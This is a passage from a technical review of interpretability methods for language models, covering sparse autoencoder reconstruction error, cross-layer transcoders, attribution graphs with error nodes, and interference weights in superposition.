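"Loss with zeros" is the loss when the activation is replaced by zeros. This usually ruins the model, so the denominator is large and a high score is easy to get. Suppose the normal loss is 2.5 nats, the loss with zeros is 12.5 and the loss with the SAE is 3.0. The SAE recovers 95% of the loss, but the geometric mean probability of the true next token falls to about 61% of its original value. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 result from OpenAI in which splicing an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

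FVU and added loss can disagree because FVU weights errors equally in every direction, while the model's output depends on some directions much more than others. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates. One has variance 99 and no effect on the answer, and the other has variance 1 and determines whether the model answers "foo" or "bar". An SAE that reproduces the high-variance coordinate exactly and replaces the low-variance one with its average has an FVU of 1%, but it removes the information the model needs to choose between the two answers. An SAE that reproduces the low-variance coordinate exactly and misses 5% of the other's variance has an FVU of about 5%, but the model's answers don't change.

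For small errors, the change in the answer's margin is approximately

```
change in margin = -g · e
```

where e = x − x̂ is the error and g is the slope of the margin with respect to the activation. If e has length 10 and g has length 0.2, the margin can change by anything from −2 to +2 nats. If e pointed in a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, the typical change would be only about 0.07.

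*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes an early experiment in which SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random perturbations of the same size. In follow-up work, this gap disappeared when the perturbations pointed from one real activation toward another. SAE errors may therefore raise the loss about as much as other changes in directions the model uses.

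### Errors that larger dictionaries do not remove

Engels and colleagues asked whether the errors were just features that the SAE had not learned. If an SAE lacks a feature, the error should contain that feature's contribution, which a linear function of the original activation can predict. They fitted a linear map from activations to errors, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on held-out activations. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half.

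"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" uses the term nonlinear error for the part of the reconstruction error that can't be predicted linearly from the activation. In middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models, nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, while the linear part shrank. In other layers the nonlinear part also fell somewhat, though there were fewer SAEs to compare. If the middle-layer pattern continues at larger sizes, adding features alone won't bring the error to zero.

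The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE reconstruction plus one part of the error, performance recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A better method of choosing feature activations reduced the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Engels and colleagues take this as evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

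O'Neill and colleagues reduced the reconstruction error by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a narrower subject. They used 195,000 medical question-and-answer texts and layer 20 of Gemma 2 models, then compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope, a public set trained on broad text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every sparsity level and recovered more of the loss. A linear map could also predict less of their remaining error, which fits the idea that broad SAEs lack many medical features.

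For in-context learning, the equivalent would be a dictionary trained on few-shot prompts, perhaps with the same format and labels as the task. It might capture features that matter only in such prompts. But the medical result concerns reconstruction and average loss, and O'Neill and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether such features make better circuits.

### How one dominant direction hides the rest

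Language models often produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. Early MLP layers write these values, which make attention heads attend to those tokens largely regardless of content. Because massive activations are so large, most of the variance in the residual stream can lie along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan found that this component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

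They call the variance outside this direction content variance. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, total FVU splits as follows:

```
total FVU = w × FVU along the dominant direction + (1 - w) × content FVU
```

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies outside it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for 99.888% of the total variance. The SAEs miss 33.0% of the remaining variance, called the content variance, but this is only 0.037% of the total. Delisle and Tan's Qwen SAEs therefore explain 99.96% of the variance by the usual measure.

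The standard SAEs left between 12% and 33% of the content variance unexplained. The table gives results for six models, with the last column showing the rise in loss from splicing the SAE into one middle layer.

| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Total FVU | Content FVU | Added loss (nats per token) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
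| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Total FVU is a poor guide to the added loss. It is about 180 times higher in Gemma-2-9B than in Qwen, yet the Gemma SAE adds less loss. Content FVU is more informative about reconstruction, but it doesn't determine the added loss either. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have activations of the same size and nearly the same content FVU, but the added loss is twice as high in Pythia. Each model's loss figure comes from a single SAE, so small differences mean little.

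To remove the problem, Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, content FVU fell from 33.0% to 21.8% and the added loss fell by 44%. In GPT-2, content FVU fell by only 2% in relative terms and the added loss by 8%. The two measures improved together, but not in proportion.

The gap between total and content FVU varies widely across SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, content FVU is typically 2–5% higher than total FVU, partly because of how their developers normalize activations. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the total. For the public Qwen Scope SAEs, it was about 100 times the total, but the ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the most extreme 0.8% of activations, using a filter similar to the one the developers used in training. A reported FVU is therefore hard to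 interpret without knowing which activations it covers and how they were scaled.

### What features and errors do to the output

The dominant direction also distorts estimates of which features matter. An SAE can represent it with one feature, or with several features whose other components cancel. Suppose the activation is 100 along the dominant direction. Two features at 60 degrees to that direction, on opposite sides of it, reproduce the activation exactly if each has an activation of 100. Each contributes 50 along the dominant direction, and their sideways components, +87 and −87, cancel. Ablating one feature removes half of the reconstruction along the dominant direction and adds a sideways error of 87, where the original activation was zero.

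Delisle and Tan found that this error outside the dominant direction accounts for most of the damage. They took the 50 features whose ablation raised the loss most and removed only the components outside that direction. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole features. These features also depend on the random starting point of training. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Adding a penalty on the size of feature activations raised the share of matched top-50 features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in FVU. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations equally well but differ in which features are most important.

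Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better control of behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of five features from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or vice versa. They counted an edit as a success only if the model did not also switch when they copied the features from a sentence in which a different noun had changed. When they excluded features near the dominant direction, edits succeeded 9% of the time in GPT-2 and 65% in Gemma-2-2B, although the GPT-2 SAEs left less content variance unexplained (14% versus 21%).

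These edits left the SAE error in place, as experiments with features often do. Li and Subramani also did this when they built feature circuits for Gemma 2 2B. They computed the error on the original prompt, added it back to the reconstruction and held it fixed, so the model with SAEs gave the same output as the original model. This lets researchers test features without first damaging the model, but information in the error still reaches later layers when the features are ablated. The error is different on a new prompt, and computing it requires running the original model. Replacement models, which use transcoders to imitate MLP layers, also reconstruct imperfectly and use error nodes to make up the difference.

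### From missing variance to a wrong answer

An FVU of 20% doesn't mean that features explain 80% of the model's behavior, because the missing part might have no effect on a task or might contain the one distinction the task needs. Even the added loss is an average over ordinary text, and a few tokens can account for most of it. Qwen's added loss of 0.115 nats could mean that the probability of every true next token falls by 11%, or that one token in 20 has its probability cut to a tenth (2.3 nats of added loss) while the rest don't change. If the affected tokens are the invented labels in a few-shot prompt, the second case would be much worse for the task.

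To measure how the variance an SAE misses affects behavior, a researcher would have to splice the SAE into the model on prompts from the task and record how much the margin changes on each one. The researcher could then compare these changes with the original margins to count how many answers flip. A forecast would also need a rule that predicts the reconstruction error's effect on new prompts, including prompts with more shots, and that covers every layer where features replace the original activations.

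Engels and colleagues found patterns in the reconstruction error that such a rule could use. A linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length for most SAEs, and tokens that were hard for small SAEs to reconstruct were usually hard for larger ones too. But the error's length only limits how far the margin can move. In the earlier example with an error of length 10, the margin could still change by anywhere from −2 to +2 nats, depending on the error's direction.

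## Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model, but it doesn't show how the model computes its next activations from them. For that, researchers use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input through a small number of active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used transcoders to produce an attribution graph for a single prompt, a diagram in which every connection between features has a numerical strength. These strengths add up exactly to the model's logits, but only because of a correction that the researchers calculate after running the model.

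### From transcoder to replacement model

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. Ameisen's team trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

```
feature activations at layer l  = JumpReLU(encoder at l × residual stream at l)
predicted MLP output at layer l = sum over layers k up to l of
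                                  (decoder from k to l × feature activations at k)
```

JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. As with an SAE, the training loss is a squared error plus a sparsity penalty, here summed over all layers.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, so one feature can replace several near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the CLT collected them all in layer 1.

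The team trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest one for Haiku had an error of about 21.7%, with an average of 235 active features per token.

The replacement model keeps the original model's attention heads but uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top token matched the original's, and was therefore correct, on 50% of these prompts. One reason for the mismatches is that an error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer,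 and the CLT was trained only on inputs from the original model.

### An exact match by construction

To get closer to the original model, Ameisen's team builds a local replacement model for one prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Compute the CLT's features from the recorded activations, and from them the predicted MLP outputs.
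3. At every layer and token position, subtract the prediction from the recorded MLP output. The difference becomes an error node.
4. Fix the attention patterns, denominators and error nodes at these values, and let the features supply the rest.

The match with the original model follows from the third step:

```
error              = actual MLP output - predicted MLP output
local model output = predicted MLP output + error = actual MLP output
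```

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's logits exactly, however bad the transcoder is. If every feature were always zero, the error nodes would equal the MLP outputs and the logits would still match. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features describe the computation correctly.

An error node's value doesn't carry over to other prompts. Suppose an MLP layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "foo" on one prompt, and the features account for 1.4, so the error node supplies 0.6. On a second prompt, the layer adds 1.0 and the features predict 1.3. Reusing the old error gives 1.9, almost twice the true value. The correct error is −0.3, but, as with SAE errors, computing it requires running the original model, which already gives the value being predicted.

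Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. Ameisen's team scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

### Tracing a path to the output

With the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight, so a feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. If the total input exceeds the feature's threshold, the feature is active and contributes to later nodes in the same way. Paths through the graph start at the prompt's tokens or at error nodes, which have no inputs, and end at the logits of the most likely next tokens.

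In one of the team's examples, the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right place. These letter features activate "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG".

Complete graphs are too large to read, since about a hundred features are active at each token position and even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen's team prunes them, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten with a 20% reduction in the share of behavior explained, and then groups related features by hand. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure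 is the team's own judgment of how often a graph was informative, so it can't serve as a success rate for predictions.

### Perturbation tests: direction and size

The local replacement model could produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. To test for this, Ameisen's team changes a group of features, injects the result into the original model, and observes whether later features and the output change as the attribution graph implies.

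In the case studies, interventions usually changed the output in the predicted direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" with 95, and the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The last digit changed to that of 9 + 9, while the tens digit stayed the same. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

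These tests are weak evidence of effect size because the team chose the strength of each intervention to get a visible effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. In the acronym example, reversing the feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer, and the team had to multiply its activation by −5 to see a clear one. They suspect that large multiples are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also tried several layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

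In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. Because the test compared only the ranks of absolute values, it measured how well the graph orders the effects by size but could not detect a wrong sign or a wrong size.

The team also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared how activations changed in later layers. They used two measures:

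- Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two changes and is 1 if they are identical.
- Normalized squared error also depends on size. If the predicted change points in exactly the right direction but is three times too large, the cosine is 1 and the error is 4.

One layer after the intervention, the cosine was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.36 even with the best possible scaling, so nearly all of the error there came from direction. In later layers, the direction became gradually less accurate, but the size became so inaccurate that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect of compounding errors catastrophic. The effect was worse for larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the missing normalization denominators, which in the original model would respond to the change.

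This evidence supports using attribution graphs to suggest mechanisms for researchers to test, but not using the strength of a long path to predict how much the output logit would fall if someone removed the path's first feature.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores, as defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of error nodes. Both are computed from the absolute values of the connections, with each node's inputs scaled to sum to one. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer's logit that reaches it from the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the logit.

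Suppose the answer's logit receives 80% of its input from feature F and 20% from an error node, and F receives 60% from the prompt's tokens and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The logit has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and F has a share of 0.6 and a weight of 0.8, so the score is 71%. Completeness gives partial credit to a computation that features explain only near the output.

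Neither score gives the size of a logit, because both ignore signs. If features contribute +4 to a logit and an error node contributes +1, the features have 80% of the influence and the total is 5. If the error node contributes −1 instead, the features still have 80%, but the total is 3.

Zhuo's team compared four ways of limiting the number of active features in cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model. JumpReLU uses a penalty, as in the original method. The three TopK variants keep a fixed number of the strongest features, chosen within each layer, across all layers, or across all layers and a batch of training tokens. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on the MLP outputs.

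| Type of CLT | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement score | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU CLT reconstructs the MLP outputs worst but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo's team attributes this to its larger number of active features, which gives the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

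*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, reports higher scores on GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. These scores don't show that its CLTs are better, because the models, CLT sizes and prompts also differ. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Qwen3-8B has 36, so a path through Qwen can have more steps, and error can enter at each one. If features supply 90% of the input at every step, 81% of the influence remains after two steps and 59% after five. The Llama CLT also had twice as many features per layer. The scores in the table are comparable with one another because they come from the same model and the same 100 prompts.

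The choice of prompts matters even more for in-context learning. Zhuo's team, following Ameisen's, kept a prompt only if the next token had not already appeared in it. This filter removes every few-shot prompt whose answer is one of the labels shown in the examples. The scores therefore don't cover tasks of the foo/bar type, even if they are informative about ordinary text.

### Good imitation by a different mechanism

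A transcoder can also have low error and still compute its output differently from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, shows this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each input. The network needs two neurons per input, one for positive and one for negative values, and a transcoder trained on varied data found the same solution.

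Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this input and outputs the whole answer. One active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, but the original network does not treat that input differently from others.

The difference matters when the input changes. Suppose the memorizing feature outputs the sum of the first three inputs minus 2, or zero if that is negative, in each of the first three positions. On the repeated input it outputs 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If the third input falls to 0.5, the network outputs 1, 1, 0.5, but the feature alone outputs 0.5, 0.5, 0.5. Other features might correct some of this error, but the memorizing feature would still be the wrong basis for predicting the change.

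As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, matching the Jacobian removed the memorizing feature but left a few others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition probably adds small entries to the Jacobian that have no role in the computation.

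Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can also match a network's output while misrepresenting how the network computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) uses a toy model that computes a Boolean function in several known steps. The CLT replaced these steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output. For example, a network might take four bits, a, b, c and d. Its first layer determines whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks that both are true. Only four of the 16 possible inputs pass the check. A CLT can assign an early feature to each of the four and let it write the answer directly into the second layer's output. The CLT's predictions are then right for every input, but its graph has no path from the first layer's results to the answer. A researcher who relied on the graph would wrongly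 expect the network's answer to survive the removal of those results.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and lengths at different layers combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers therefore counts as 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of those vectors would count as 4. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where CLTs and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behavior. The true circuits in these models are unknown, so the disagreement doesn't show which account is wrong.

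Some results from CLTs for large models fit this explanation. Zhuo's CLT used 13.8 active features per token in layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, and 0.9 in the last layer. Zhuo's team attributes the surplus in early layers to features that write to later layers with little added penalty.

### Replies from users of transcoders

In response to these objections, Olah points out that a transcoder has to match the original model's activations after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. This argument is stronger for single-layer transcoders than for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose early features can supply a later layer's output directly.

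Ameisen's team had described the problem when they introduced the method. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers, and the CLT hides this. They accepted the risk to get shorter, more readable graphs. On an analogy prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. In the perturbation tests, single-layer transcoders predicted directions about as well as CLTs, and in the largest ones the errors in size built up slightly faster. Switching to single-layer transcoders would therefore not fix the errors in size.

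For forecasting, it doesn't matter if a transcoder's mechanism differs from the original model's, as long as its predictions are right. But neither low reconstruction error on familiar text nor an exact match on a single prompt shows that its predictions will be right on new prompts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether reconstruction is the right target. They distinguish it from replacement, which is how closely the model's next-token probabilities after the substitution match the original model's. They measure replacement with KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

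In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most strongly active neurons of the MLP and passed the result through a trained linear map. This sparse version had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. So for transcoders, as for SAEs, a lower FVU doesn't guarantee a better substitute. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, since the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, but the pattern held in several models.

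They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, and these copies account for most of what transcoders get right about the MLP's Jacobian. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone reached the same value, while all the others together reached about 0.05. Most of the dictionary was therefore of little use for predicting how an output will change, at least for small changes. These results come mainly from single-layer transcoders. In their preliminary test of two CLTs, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

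The replacement score is easier to measure than to optimize. Draye and colleagues tried to train on it directly and got unstable, noisy results, so they still train on reconstruction.

### Fixed attention and in-context learning

In-context learning depends on attention to find the relevant examples, but attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen's team gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came before "Sally", so it omits the matching step of induction. On a multiple-choice question, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt without showing how the model knew that option B was correct. The team writes that in many such cases the graphs are essentially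 useless.

In Gao and Gao's foo/bar circuit, suppose the new sentence is pleasant and the reader heads put 70% of their attention on "foo" labels. A researcher then changes the features that mark the sentence as pleasant, so that it looks like a complaint. In the original model, the reader heads would shift their attention to "bar" labels, but in the local replacement model they keep 70% of it on "foo" and go on copying it, however accurate the features are. The perturbation tests described above don't reveal this error, because Ameisen's team fixed the attention patterns in the original model too.

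Attribution graphs also do not predict learning curves. A graph for a four-shot prompt contains attention weights for four labels. With a fifth example, the softmax redistributes attention over all five, and the graph does not determine the new weights.

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied transcoder graphs to Qwen-3 models that, among other tasks, answered questions from stored facts placed in their context. For each model, the team measured how much the answer's probability dropped after ablating the ten main features of the answering circuit, and how much it dropped after ablating random active features in the same layers. The difference between the two drops was 0.374 in the 4-billion-parameter model. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model it was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero, although that model answered 34% of the questions correctly and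 the team reports 98.7% top-token fidelity for its replacement model.

Mao's team describes fixed attention as a deliberate control that isolates how MLP layers transform information once attention has moved it, so they limit their claim of "no detectable signal" to the MLP pathway. This defense is reasonable, but it doesn't explain where the small model's correct answers come from. They could depend on attention or on MLP features outside the top ten. The number of ablated features matters in larger models. When the 8-billion-parameter model extracts facts from a conversation, ablating 100 features instead of 10 increased the difference from 0.224 to 0.358.

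Attention scores can in principle be split among features as well. With the normalization denominators fixed, a head's score for one pair of positions is

```
score = sum over features i at the attending position
        and features j at the attended position of
        (activation of i × activation of j × weight of the pair)
```

plus similar terms for tokens and error nodes. With a hundred active features at each position, this comes to 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. Ameisen's team adds that a single behavior may be spread over several heads, so an analysis of one head could mislead. Even a complete list of terms gives only the scores, and the softmax still has to turn them into attention weights.

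Draye and colleagues still fix the attention patterns in their 2026 library. They call attention an important next step, cite a 2025 paper on it by Kamath and colleagues, and plan to adopt an approach from their own earlier work.

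## Interference between features that share the same dimensions

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but a forecast has to cover prompts that nobody has run yet. The weights are the same on every prompt, but superposition makes it hard to read the connections between features directly from them, because features that share dimensions appear connected even when the connection does nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding this problem was a main reason their group at Anthropic drew its graphs one prompt at a time.

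### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has to store three features in a space with only two dimensions. The best it can do is to spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

```
feature 1 = ( 1.000,  0.000)
feature 2 = (-0.500,  0.866)
feature 3 = (-0.500, -0.866)
```

The model stores an activation by multiplying it by the feature's direction, and reads it back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that direction. The dot product of any two of the three features' directions is −0.5. If feature 1 has an activation of 1 and the others are off, the readings for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The false readings for features 2 and 3 are called interference.

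| Active features (each at 1) | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After setting negative readings to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, removes all the interference when one feature is active. When two are active, their readings are half of what they should be, and when all three are active, the readings are zero. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on only 0.7% of inputs, so the arrangement rarely does harm.

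Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small trained networks find such arrangements. Their networks compressed a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstructed it with a ReLU and a constant b (W holds the feature directions as its columns):

```
reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀW × features + b)
```

The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when features were often active, but stored more when features were rarely active. Five equally important features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, so activating one feature gave a reading of about +0.31 on each of its two neighbors. A ReLU alone doesn't remove this positive interference, so the networks learned a negative bias b, which subtracts a small amount from every reading before the ReLU is applied.

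How much interference remains depends on how the next part of the model reads the features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a given type of decoder can still recover each one to a stated accuracy. With two features in one dimension, a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly if they are rare enough.

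Real models have many more dimensions than the toy networks, so the overlaps are smaller, but more features are active at once. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about ±0.04. If a hundred other features are active at 1, their overlaps with a given feature add an error of about ±0.36 to its reading. Interference might be worse in few-shot prompts, because invented labels and repeated formats could activate combinations of features that are rare in ordinary text. The toy networks do not test this conjecture.

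### Virtual weights and interference weights

A virtual weight measures how strongly one feature feeds another through the residual stream. In the simplest case, it is the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads. The model stores these two directions but not the virtual weight itself.

Suppose the triangle model should pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, it would have only three nonzero weights, each a 1 connecting a feature to its own copy. Its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW, which include those three and also six weights of −0.5 between unrelated features. These six are interference weights, apparent connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

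Olah, Turner and Conerly studied a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The model stores 2,000 numbers, which determine 10,000 virtual weights. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the useful weights were positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

They give two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight an uncompressed model would have. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if ablating it does not raise the loss. The 2026 experiment described below uses the second definition because nobody knows what weights an uncompressed version of a real language model would have.

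In the simple toy model, useful weights are larger than interference weights, so a researcher could discard the small ones. This works less well in real models. To imitate them, Olah and colleagues compressed a more complicated circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions, and the two kinds of weight overlapped in size. They call their note very preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

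Interference weights also affect the model's computation. The note mentions a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Researchers can reasonably ignore these weights when studying what a model has learned, but when forecasting a probability they can do so only if the weights' combined effect is small.

### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

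In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. Their model, trained on English text and code, has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalization, so every path through it is a fixed product of matrices. They imitated the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, then wrote out every virtual weight among tokens, positions, features and output logits.

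| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens and positions to logits | 21 |
| Tokens and positions to features | 21 |
| Features to logits | 17 |
| Tokens and positions to logits, through the four heads | 84 |
| Tokens and positions to features, through the four heads | 84 |
| Pairs of tokens and positions to attention scores, in the four heads | 105 |
| Total | 331 |

The expanded model has more than 100 times as many weights as the original, and it gives exactly the same output with an error term for whatever the transcoder misses.

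When the text reads "ACETYLCHOLIN", ending in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a logit is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Of the other paths through the model, attention contributes most to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score.

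### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

```
effectiveness(w) = 1/2 × average over tokens of Var_p(a)
```

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit at a given point in the text, and Var_p(a) is the variance of those numbers when each counts in proportion to the probability p of its token. The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, in nats. They call it Fisher effectiveness, after the Fisher information matrix from which the formula comes. For a weight that feeds only the logit of token j, it becomes

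```
effectiveness(w) = 1/2 × w² × average of [s² × p_j × (1 - p_j)]
```

where s is the activation of the source, which for a token is 1 if the token is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two weights have their sources present, one of size 4 feeding a token with probability 0.0001 and the other of size 1 feeding a token with probability 0.3. The larger weight changes the predictions by 0.0008 nats and the smaller one by 0.105, about 130 times as much. The formula is approximate, and the exact divergence for the smaller weight is 0.090.

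Helpfulness is the average change in the loss when the weight is ablated, so it has a sign. For a weight that feeds one logit, the change at each point in the text is

```
change in loss = log(1 - p_j × (1 - e^(-s×w)))  + (s × w, if j is the true next token)
```

Ablating the weight of size 1 lowers the probability of token j from 30% to 14%. The loss rises by 0.79 if j comes next and falls by 0.21 if it doesn't, so the weight lowers the average loss only if j comes next more than 21% of the time. Its effectiveness is 0.105 whether or not j comes next, because the formula doesn't depend on the actual next token.

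A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a great deal of text to tell whether it helps or hurts on average. Turner's team estimated effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens, but could measure helpfulness only for worked examples and random samples, using a billion tokens for the samples.

### Which connections mattered

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". Across all weights from "IN" to the logits, size was only weakly related to helpfulness.

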